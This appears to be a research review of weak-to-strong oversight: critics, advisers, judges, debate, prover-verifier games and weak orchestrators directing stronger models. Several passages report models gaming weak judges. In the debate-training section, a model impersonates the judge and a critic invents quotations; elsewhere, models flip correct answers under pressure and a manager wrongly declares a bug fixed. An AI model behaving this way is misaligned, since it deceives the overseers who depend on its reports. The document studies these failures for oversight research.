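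Training a critic on final results can reduce how often its advice ruins correct answers. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic trained for competitive programming. After ordinary fine-tuning, revisions based on its comments repaired 3.5 per cent of all solutions but broke 3.0 per cent, so the success rate rose only from 7.9 to 8.4 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the revisions repaired 4.7 per cent and broke 0.9 per cent, and the success rate reached 11.8 per cent. Nearly two thirds of the extra improvement came from breaking fewer correct programs. In these runs the critic and the model writing the programs started as the same model, but the trained critic also helped the stronger GPT-4o, raising its success rate by up to 23.5 per cent in relative terms.

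How easily a strong model gives in to a wrong argument seems to depend mostly on the model itself. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) showed seven models a coherent argument for a wrong answer after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. The models abandoned the right answer between 17.5 and 97.3 per cent of the time. Which model was challenged explained 77 per cent of the variation, while which model wrote the argument explained only 12 per cent. The weakest model wrote the least persuasive arguments, which is mildly encouraging for weak supervision. However, the arguments were deliberately wrong, so the experiment measures how easily models give in, not how often an honest adviser would mislead them. The models were also tested with their step-by-step reasoning switched off.

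Wynn and Satija (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debates between models of unequal ability could lower accuracy even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones, because models changed correct answers to incorrect ones to agree with their peers.

A model resists pushback better when it can check the answer. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) measures how often models gave in to pushback after answering a puzzle correctly. They gave in 3.0 per cent of the time on puzzles they could usually solve and 38.6 per cent of the time on puzzles they usually got wrong. With reasoning at its highest setting, they never gave in on the harder puzzles. A weak critic is therefore likely to do the most damage on problems the strong model can only just solve, which are also where a user has most reason to pay for the stronger model. Extra reasoning may prevent some of this damage.

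Training a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it less responsive to good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, a Llama model gave in 33 points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown good evidence. The trade-off did not appear on every dataset, and training on both behaviours together reduced it but did not eliminate it. A strong model that has learned to ignore its supervisor's bad advice may therefore also ignore good advice.

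### Assistance or oversight

Most of these experiments arguably test assistance rather than oversight. An adviser that helps GPT-5.2 with tax problems is working towards the same goal as GPT-5.2. Oversight matters most when the strong model would otherwise do something its users don't want, and a higher test score doesn't show that advice would work then.

In another experiment by Asawa and colleagues, each user wanted reviews of a particular length, such as 10 words or 1,000. Neither the strong model nor the adviser was told these preferences. The adviser learned them from the scores and passed them on, and GPT-4o mini then scored 0.94 out of 1. Across three tests of this kind, GPT-5 earned at least 85 per cent of the possible score with advice, compared with 40 to 60 per cent without it. A small model that can pass on a preferred review length to a larger one can also pass on which customer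 records are off limits.

In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use advice for something closer to oversight. When their small guardian model detects a risky request, it adds a short warning to the request and lets the main model decide how to respond. Many safety filters replace the main model's answer with a refusal instead, so the guardian's approach should mean fewer refusals of harmless requests. The guardian can also point out that a request is full of typing errors or asks for live data the main model does not have. An AI judge preferred the answers with advice in 63.1 per cent of cases with noisy text and 68.8 per cent of cases that tested honesty about the model's limits. Advice from GPT-4o, which was not trained for the role, made answers to noisy text worse more often than better. The guardian added between 2 and 10 per cent to response times, depending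 on how many requests were harmful.

Those preference figures do not cover harmful requests, so they don't measure how often the main model heeds a warning to refuse a request. Advice also works only if the strong model takes it. Asawa and colleagues let strong models decide when to consult the adviser, and the most capable ones rarely did. For a cooperative model on a familiar task, that may be the right choice and does no harm. But a model with aims of its own could ignore a correct warning just as easily, and an adviser could not stop it.

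## Experiments in which a strong model must satisfy a weaker judge

A strong model can ignore an adviser, but it cannot ignore a judge that decides which answers take effect or which habits training reinforces. Satisfying the judge becomes the model's goal. Suppose the model proves a theorem with a short argument that the judge cannot follow, and the judge scores it zero out of ten. The judge then gives nine to a longer, more confidently worded proof with a hidden gap. If developers train the model on these scores, it will learn to write proofs like the second one.

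A weak judge can therefore reduce a strong model's capabilities in two ways. The model may never show an ability because the judge doesn't reward it, which could happen even if the judge never accepted a wrong answer. Or the model may direct its ability toward persuading the judge, which helps it only if the judge accepts some wrong answers.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A small example shows both costs without any training. A strong model gets half of its answers to hard questions right, and it writes *n* answers to each question. The judge accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, then picks at random from those it accepted. If it accepted none, it picks at random from all of them. The chance that it picks a right answer is

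0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ

| Answers per question | At least one is right | The judge picks a right one | The same, if one answer in 50 contains a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 2 | 75% | 65% | 62% |
| 5 | 97% | 78% | 71% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 80% | 68% |
| 32 | nearly 100% | 80% | 42% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 80% | 11% |

When the strong model writes eight answers to a question, at least one is almost always right, but the judge picks a right one only four times in five. Generating more answers does not help, so the user still gets a wrong answer to a fifth of the questions, even though the model can answer them.

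In the last column, one answer in 50 is wrong but contains something that always earns top marks from this judge, such as a false claim that a famous theorem settles the question. Accuracy peaks when the judge chooses from about five answers. A set of 100 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of these wrong answers, and the judge picks one whenever that happens. The judge's average score for the chosen answer keeps rising as the set grows, even after accuracy starts to fall.

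### When the score rises and the quality falls

Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it using a "gold-standard" judge model in place of people, because collecting enough human ratings would have been impractical. The researchers trained other judge models to predict the gold-standard judge's preferences, optimised language models against these imitations, and used the gold-standard judge to measure true quality. Over-optimisation occurred both when they picked the best of many answers and when they used reinforcement learning.

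For reinforcement learning, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

true reward = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where *d* measures how far training has moved the model's outputs from where they started (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence). α reflects how much the model gains early on, and β how quickly the judge's flaws eat into the gain. True reward peaks when *d* equals e^(α/β − 1). With α = 3 and β = 1, the peak is a reward of 7.4 at *d* = 7.4, and by *d* = 20 the whole gain has gone. Lowering β to 0.75 would double the peak reward to about 15, so a modest improvement in the judge could make a large difference. The same curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate judge model.

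The values of α and β depend on the judge's size and on how much data it learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study found no explicit law for the amount of data, although the pattern for size was cleaner.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) also varied the judge's size. They trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems, using a judge's score as the only reward, until its accuracy fell below 20 per cent. Then they trained the judge on a mixture of right and wrong solutions from that run and repeated the process. The judges' pretraining compute ranged from a ten-thousandth of the strong model's to the same amount. With larger judges, the strong model reached a higher peak accuracy, and the judges needed fewer rounds to become robust.

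A judge's error rate is a poor guide to how much harm it will do in training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on verdicts with errors deliberately added. When the verifier rejected 5 per cent of good answers and accepted 5 per cent of bad ones, the model's peak score on unit tests was 0.892 out of 1. When both rates were 30 per cent, the peak was still 0.869.

If the errors are random, they make the reward noisier, but a right answer still earns more on average than a wrong one. The difference is 1 minus the two error rates, or 0.4 when both are 30 per cent. When both are 50 per cent, the verdict is a coin toss, and the model trained on it reached a peak score of 0.781. The gain over that score with 30 per cent errors was about four fifths of the gain with 5 per cent errors. These figures come from runs with a single random seed, so differences of a point or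 two mean little.

A real judge tends to repeat its mistakes, and a model can discover them during training. The trick in the table above appears in only 2 per cent of answers, but it does far more damage than the judge's random errors when there are many answers to choose from.

### Prover-verifier games

The main experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, gave the clearest early measurement of what a strong model loses when it must make its work checkable. The strong model, called the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems. A much smaller model, called the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. In the main runs, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the prover.

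The prover plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In both, it should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's solutions should be correct and the sneaky prover's should be wrong. If the sneaky prover cannot succeed, a high score from the verifier is good evidence that a solution is correct.

Each round starts by training the verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier provers, so that it learns to give the right ones higher scores. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning against this verifier, in both roles, until the sneaky solutions score as well as the helpful ones. These solutions are added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. Only the data carries over, because both models restart from their original weights each time. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover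 needed more and more training to find a trick that worked.

The reward rule shows how a judge can suppress good work. The verifier scores a batch of solutions to the same problem. If a helpful solution scores above the batch average, the prover's reward is the difference between the two scores when the answer is right, and minus that difference when it is wrong. Any solution at or below the average receives −1, even if it is correct. The researchers also tried a rule that put correctness first, but with that rule the verifier did not consistently become harder to fool, possibly because they had not tuned the settings well.

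In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues also trained the same prover only on whether its final answer was right. Training for checkability improved accuracy half as much as this training did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60 per cent after training for checkability and 80 per cent after training only for correctness, which means a retention ratio of 75 per cent and twice as many wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

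The prover lost accuracy even though its training used an answer key, and in the helpful role it could earn a positive reward only with a right answer. Persuasion alone is therefore unlikely to explain the loss. Part of it may come from the design of the experiment. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and the researchers suspect this happened because it shared weights with the sneaky prover.

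In return, the helpful prover's final solutions were as easy for people to check as those it wrote before training, and considerably more accurate. The prover trained only for correct answers began to solve each problem in several different ways, and later its text became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check a solution made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. However, the method needs problems with known answers.

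Narrowing the gap between prover and verifier did not always improve results. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute gave similar results. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover remained accurate but its output was hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though poorly chosen training settings may also have been responsible.

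### Separating the answer from the explanation

In these games, the prover writes a single text that serves as both its working and its explanation to the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues recognised that this might exaggerate the tax, since a model could solve the problem however works best and explain the solution afterwards.

Kim and Lee tested this by training one model, the solver, only for correct answers and using a second, the translator, to rewrite each solution for the verifier without changing the answer. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver scored 57.0 per cent and the translated solutions scored 56.9 per cent. A prover trained in a game like OpenAI's scored only 22.3 per cent. In a separate check, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so translation lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

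This is good evidence that most of the tax is avoidable, at least on easy problems and with small models (the solver was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2). But nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee also mention another possible cause of the original tax, which is that the prover had no space to reason before writing its solution. Their method takes extra computation, because a second model has to rewrite every solution. The translation also may not reflect how the solver found its answer, which matters to a supervisor looking for bad intentions as well as wrong answers.

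Among existing models, the more accurate ones tend to reason less clearly, but the relationship is weak. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models part of a larger model's reasoning and tested whether they could finish the problem. Across 12 larger models, the correlation between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helped the small models was −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked second to last in helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the four most accurate, ranked first. The models differ in many other ways, so the correlation does not show how much accuracy any one of them would lose by reasoning more clearly.

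### Debate and consultancy

A judge may do better if strong models help it. In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. In debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors.

Early experiments often gave the debaters a story that the judge could not read. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, debate helped weaker judges in this setting, but this may have been partly because the debaters quoted the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered a wider range of tasks and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but not significantly better than when they answered alone without the text. Consultancy is also easy to beat when experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive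 Proof* (2026) notes that many human errors in such consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' accuracy before and after they read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known technologies, and each had two possible answers.

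| Judge | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People without expertise | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but debate did not reliably help the AI judges. Adding more AI judges to a panel did not help significantly either. The human judges improved, but 58 per cent is still not far above guessing. A strong model that learned from their verdicts would often receive a reward for a wrong answer.

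In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes its own answer to a programming or logic problem, and a critic decides whether to agree. Three of the five pairs of models they tested met both conditions, and in those pairs the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's view without checking it.

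In the successful pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers matters more in training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the strong model for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A single critique helped as much as a longer exchange and takes less computing. With only five pairs, though, the condition is a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

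### How success falls as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often a weaker supervisor beats a stronger model that is trying to get past it. They use Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

supervisor's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − supervisor's rating)/400))

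Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in each of four games, one as a supervisor and one as an opponent. If the opponent's rating is 400 points higher, the supervisor wins one game in eleven. They then plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This let them estimate the results for pairs of models with any gap in general ability.

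"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often oversight succeeds when the stronger model is 400 Elo points above its overseer in general capability. The estimates are 13.5 per cent in Mafia, where players must find a liar in their group, 10.0 per cent in finding backdoors hidden in code, and 9.4 per cent in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from a company. The estimate for debate is 51.7 per cent, but a judge that guessed would be right half the time. These figures assume the best possible chain of supervisors, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one until the chain reaches the target. Under the paper's mathematical model, a single supervisor facing the whole gap could do no better.

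The outcome depends on how quickly each side improves with capability, as well as on the capability gap between them. In debate, better judges won more often, but debaters did not become harder to judge as they improved. In the code game, attackers improved faster with capability than inspectors did. Stronger attackers gained by writing backdoors that worked more often, as their working backdoors were no harder to spot. The opponents had been told to cheat, so the success rates do not show how much capability a cooperative model would lose under the same supervisor.

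### Training with a critic in the room

Dung and Mai (2025) wrote in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that they knew of no demonstration that training on an AI judge's feedback works when the judge is substantially weaker than the model being trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since come closer to one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge itself solved 66.7 per cent of the test problems, and the larger model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

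| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Points below the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 4.7 |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% | 2.6 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 0 |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45 per cent of the gap, but they measure the gap from the result with the judge alone. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is normally measured from the judge's own accuracy, which gives 0.56 for the judge alone and 0.76 with the critic.

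Peak accuracy overstates how well the judge alone would work in practice. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the judge's score kept rising, and only someone with the correct answers could have known when to stop. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. For work without an answer key, this stability probably matters more than the two extra points.

When the model faced the judge alone, it learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic, and to declare problems flawed. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained impersonation by the time training was 30 per cent complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Persuasion also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses on every question.

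The critic was the same model in a different role, and its reward rose whenever the judge rejected the solution. This discouraged most of the tricks, but the critic learned its own. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to short replies, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the first model reply to the critique restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

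Limits of 50 to 150 words restrained the critic but left it less room to explain a subtle error. Another test suggests that the judge may fail to use some of what a critic knows. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the critic's arguments may have changed them too rarely.

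Debate training also takes more computing. The researchers made each learning step a quarter of its usual size to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch taught the model to solve problems, while the rest taught it to criticise solutions.

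## Experiments in which a weaker model plans and delegates to stronger ones

A strong model supervised by a critic or a judge still reads the whole task and decides how to approach it. An orchestrator takes over that decision, and it may assign the strong model the wrong part of the problem without showing it the rest.

### How an orchestrator works

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen et al., 2026) tested orchestrators on questions such as which castle stands in the city where the band behind *Never Too Loud* formed. The orchestrator works out that it needs to identify the band, then the city, then the castle. It sends a search request to a worker, which returns a short answer. The orchestrator adds that answer to a running record, decides what to ask next, and stops when it has enough information to reply.

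In one run, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B filled every role. After three searches found nothing, a reworded search identified the band as Danko Jones, from Toronto, and another found Casa Loma. Without tools, the same model guessed the Tower of London.

The orchestrator in *ODSA* (2026) does even less of the work and never attempts the problem itself. It sends instructions to fresh copies of the same model and accepts one of their solutions as the answer. Each worker also receives the original problem, so it has some chance of detecting a bad instruction.

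A bad plan can eliminate the benefit of a stronger worker. If the orchestrator wrongly classifies *Never Too Loud* as a film and assigns the worker only to find the director's birthplace, even a stronger worker will return the wrong city.

Messages between the models also lose information. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, the independent researcher Rui Liu had managers plan software repairs from workers' written reports, without opening the code. One repair needed an extra parameter that the reports did not mention, so the plan left it out, and the repair succeeded only when the worker found the omission on its own. Letting managers read the code did not solve the problem, because in early trials on five tasks they tended to declare the bug already fixed.

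Finally, an orchestrator can receive a correct answer and choose a wrong one. In *OrchSLM*, Zhang and Yao (2026) had seven small models answer questions independently, then used formulas based on agreement and past accuracy to pick an answer. On competition mathematics, at least one model was right 85.4 per cent of the time, but the best formula picked a right answer 79.4 per cent of the time. On difficult science questions, the figures were 78.5 and 43.3 per cent.

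The larger gap, in science, is misleading because each question has only four options. At least one of seven models guessing at random would be right 87 per cent of the time. The six-point loss in mathematics, where lucky guesses are rare, is a better guide to how much ability a poor choice wastes. Accuracy usually peaked with three or four models, since extra models also brought wrong answers that looked well supported.

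### The cost of splitting up the work

Even a capable manager has drawbacks. Kim and colleagues, whose study first appeared in December 2025, tested nine commercial models working alone and in four kinds of team. They used six sets of tasks, two of which only eight models attempted, giving 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. In the main experiment every member of a team was the same model, so the results show the effect of dividing the work when the manager is no weaker than its workers.

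| Task | Single agent | Team with an orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are largely independent. One worker read company filings, another followed regulation and news, a third assessed operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In crafting, each step depends on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, even though the lookup was instant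 and every worker could already see the inventory.

Teams with an orchestrator took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, an overhead of 285 per cent. Kim and colleagues report that both had the same reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens per task. Spread evenly, that is roughly 670 tokens per turn for the single agent but only 170 for the team, which is very little for keeping track of a long plan.

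Orchestrators did prevent some errors. Workers and single agents sometimes omit a fact established earlier in the task, and the rate of these omissions fell from 16–25 per cent to 8 per cent when an orchestrator combined the results.

This arrangement may harm strong models more than weak ones. On 20 software repairs, working in a team with an orchestrator raised GPT-5 nano's score from 5 to 35 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 70 to 55. Twenty tasks are too few to measure either change precisely, but the directions fit the study's broader finding that teams help least when a single agent already does well.

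### Weak managers over strong workers

In a smaller part of the study, teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company answered web research questions that required information from several sites.

| Models | Weak manager, strong workers | Strong manager, weak workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 | 42% | 37% | 43% or 32% |
| GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 | 21% | 19% | 34% |
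| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro | 23% | 18% | 37% |

The Claude result depends on which baseline is right. In one chart, the all-strong team scores 0.32, so the team with the weak manager (0.42) beats it by 10 points, or 31 per cent. A table in the same paper shows the weak manager's team one point behind, which implies a baseline of 0.43. Kim and colleagues use the higher baseline in their discussion of the study's limitations, where they report that seven mixed teams with an orchestrator trailed their all-strong counterparts by 12.6 points on average. The 31 per cent gain is therefore poor evidence that a weak manager can improve on a strong one.

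The OpenAI and Google teams lost 13 and 14 points under weak managers, more than a third of the all-strong score. On about 100 questions, losses that large are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are measured against an all-strong team, and the mixed-team results do not include the strong model working alone. The all-strong team is probably a fair substitute, since adding an orchestrator made almost no difference to web research on average.

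General ability was a poor predictor of how well a model managed. On the study's composite index of reasoning, knowledge and coding, GPT-5 nano scores 59, above both Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 42 and the "strong" Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55. Yet GPT-5 nano's team lost far more performance than Claude Sonnet 3.7's. The manager scored 12 points below its worker in the OpenAI pair and 13 points below in the Claude pair, so something other than the capability gap must explain the difference, perhaps how clearly each manager writes instructions or how well its workers handle vague ones.

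### Training a small model to manage

Those managers had no special training for the role. *ToolOrchestra*, published by NVIDIA in November 2025, describes an 8-billion-parameter manager trained for it with reinforcement learning. The manager is built from Qwen3-8B and can call on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, several open models, a search engine and a tool for running code. During training, it attempts each task eight times, with up to 50 turns per attempt.

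Only successful attempts earn a reward, which is a weighted sum of scores for correctness, cost, speed and use of the tools the user prefers. Training compares the eight attempts, so if three succeed and the user cares about cost, the cheapest of the three gets the strongest reinforcement. The researchers also varied which tools were available and what they cost, so that the manager would have to read their descriptions rather than memorise which model to call.

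They tested the result on very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam), on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles (FRAMES), and on customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies (τ²-Bench).

| System | Academic questions | Wikipedia research | Customer service | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone, with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents |
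| Trained 8B manager | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents |
| Untrained 8B manager | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents |
| GPT-5 as manager, untrained | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents |

The costs are averages over the academic and Wikipedia questions. With basic tools and no stronger models to call, Qwen3-8B scored 4.7, 26.5 and 40.7 on the three tests, so most of the trained system's ability came from its workers.

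This is the best evidence so far that a weak planner can direct a strong model with no visible loss. GPT-5 alone spent about three times as much, so a larger budget does not explain the managed system's lead. However, some of the lead may come from models that specialise in mathematics and code, which the manager could call and GPT-5 alone could not. The customer-service baseline is also uncertain. OpenAI had reported 84.2 for GPT-5, but the NVIDIA team got only 77.7 when it tried to reproduce that result. The managed system scored four points below OpenAI's figure.

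Without training, the same 8-billion-parameter manager achieved between 87 and 93 per cent of GPT-5's score, mainly by handing over the work. In a pilot test on 300 academic questions, it sent 73 per cent of its calls to GPT-5, despite instructions to keep costs down. When GPT-5 was the manager, it sent 98 per cent of its calls to itself or GPT-5 mini, and most of them went to GPT-5 mini. This probably explains why GPT-5 did so much worse as a manager than alone. A weak manager that delegates to the strongest worker can therefore preserve more ability than a strong manager that delegates to weaker ones.

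Deferring works less well when the choice of worker is harder. The researchers replaced the workers with models that had not been used in the manager's training, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.1. With these workers, the untrained 8B manager scored 12.6, 34.9 and 38.3, while Opus alone with basic tools scored 19.8, 63.5 and 46.0. On Wikipedia research, the untrained manager's score was a little over half of Opus's. The trained manager scored 22.0, 73.8 and 48.8 with the same workers, at less than half the cost of Opus alone, so it had evidently learned something more general than when to call GPT-5.

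### Skills that weak managers lack

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve managers the same set of workers, so that differences in score would come from the management. Each manager could read only text and open only some of the files, so it had to delegate the rest, including images, recordings and videos. The workers were versions of Google's open model Gemma 4, the largest with 31 billion parameters.

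Teams under eleven of the twelve managers completed between 57 and 74 per cent of the 258 rounds of work. When Gemma 4 managed copies of itself, the team completed 146 rounds, but the same workers completed 89 (34.5 per cent) under the twelfth manager, GLM-4.7-Flash. GLM-4.7-Flash is probably the weaker model, and if so, weak management caused a large loss. The experiment had no run in which a worker did the whole job alone, so it is unclear how much the workers would have achieved unmanaged. Most of the other managers were at least as capable as their workers, so their results provide little evidence about weak supervision.

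GLM-4.7-Flash scored 57 per cent on a measure of whether image and audio specialists received images and audio, while every other manager scored about 93 per cent or more. It also made fewer than half as many calls to workers as any other manager, and almost never ran them in parallel through a planned workflow.

The manager was worst at deciding what its workers should have access to. On average, they used 12 per cent of the files and 22 per cent of the kinds of tools it gave them. The strongest managers also gave too much access, though to a lesser degree, and none had workers that used more than 50 per cent of the files they were given. Unneeded access doesn't necessarily stop a worker from finishing its task, but it fills the worker's context with irrelevant material and increases the damage a misbehaving worker could do. In a system meant to keep a strong model under control, giving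 too much access is arguably a worse failing than scoring a few points lower.

Two other mistakes were common among managers of all strengths. Some relied on an incorrect written transcript instead of sending the recording to a worker. Others acknowledged a correction in conversation but did not correct the document they had already produced. A higher price did not guarantee a much better manager. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 59 per cent of the rounds for $1.70, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62 per cent for $39.70.

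Long sequences of delegation seem especially hard for weaker models. According to *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), most models fail to keep a plan coherent over many steps, particularly if they have short context windows or follow instructions imprecisely. *The Harness Effect* (2026) compares six models before and after they began working within an orchestration framework. Of 48 model-task combinations, 30 improved and seven got worse. All seven involved the three smaller models, and six were on the tasks that needed the most orchestration.

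Liu's software-repair experiment tested a weak manager more directly, but with an equally weak worker. GPT-5 mini solved 22 of 50 tasks alone and 21 when another copy of GPT-5 mini managed it. A test of this size cannot settle whether the manager did any harm, and Liu also found a one-task difference between two runs with identical settings, which solved five and four of the same ten tasks. The difference in token use was much clearer. Liu estimated that the managed pair used about 75,000 tokens per task and the single agent 15,000.

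*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* does not test a weak manager directing a strong worker, so it cannot show how much capability a strong worker would lose. A strong worker might recognise a bad plan and fix the bug anyway, since Liu's workers received the full problem description on their first attempt.

How much freedom the worker has probably matters here. Under a strong manager, a weak worker succeeded 26 times out of 50 when it had to follow the plan exactly, 27 when it could use its own judgement throughout, and 32 when it had freedom on the first attempt and exact instructions on later ones. A strong worker under a weak manager would probably need to keep that freedom for longer, because the manager's corrections, like its plans, would be less reliable.

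### Is the planner or the worker the limit?

A system is planner-limited if a better planner would improve it more than better workers would, and worker-limited if the reverse is true. A weak planner would waste much of its stronger workers' ability in a planner-limited system but preserve most of it in a worker-limited one.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the workers' strength matters more than the manager's. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak manager did better than weak workers under a strong one. But the differences were only two to five points on about 100 questions, so each could easily be due to chance.

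Żywot and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They put an 8-billion-parameter manager over workers of three sizes and tested the teams on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search. They also switched the manager's step-by-step reasoning on and off.

| System | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8B manager, 1.7B workers | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| 8B manager, 8B workers | 12.7% | 23.0% |
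| 8B manager, 32B workers | 13.3% | 23.6% |
| 32B model alone, with tools | 20.6% | 23.0% |

Without reasoning, the 32B workers under the smaller manager scored only 65 per cent of what the 32B model scored alone. With reasoning, the managed system got one more of the 165 questions right than the 32B model alone, and the size of the workers made almost no difference.

These figures show that the manager's reasoning matters, but not that the manager has to be large. With reasoning switched on for every model and 8B workers in both teams, the 8B manager scored 24.8 per cent and a 32B manager scored 21.2 per cent. A developer with a weak manager may gain more by switching on its reasoning than by replacing it with a bigger model.

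The two studies gave their workers very different jobs. In Żywot and colleagues' system, each request to a worker produced a single reply, such as the result of a search, the output of a short program or the contents of a file. The manager did nearly all the thinking. On competition mathematics, it stopped delegating once it could reason, and solved the problems itself. A 32B model can show little of its ability when its job is to run one search. Kim and colleagues' workers could take up to three steps in each of five rounds. They had to choose searches, read the results and decide what to look for next, which gave strong workers more to contribute.

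The managers also differed in ability. Qwen3-8B answered under 5 per cent of the GAIA questions without tools or reasoning, whereas even the weakest managers in the other study were commercial models. A manager below some level of competence cannot write a usable plan, and better workers cannot make up for that. The 4-billion-parameter planner that failed to produce valid plans for scientific questions seems to have been below that level. Above it, the quality of the workers may limit performance instead. This would reconcile the two studies, but neither tested the full range of managers and workers on the same tasks.

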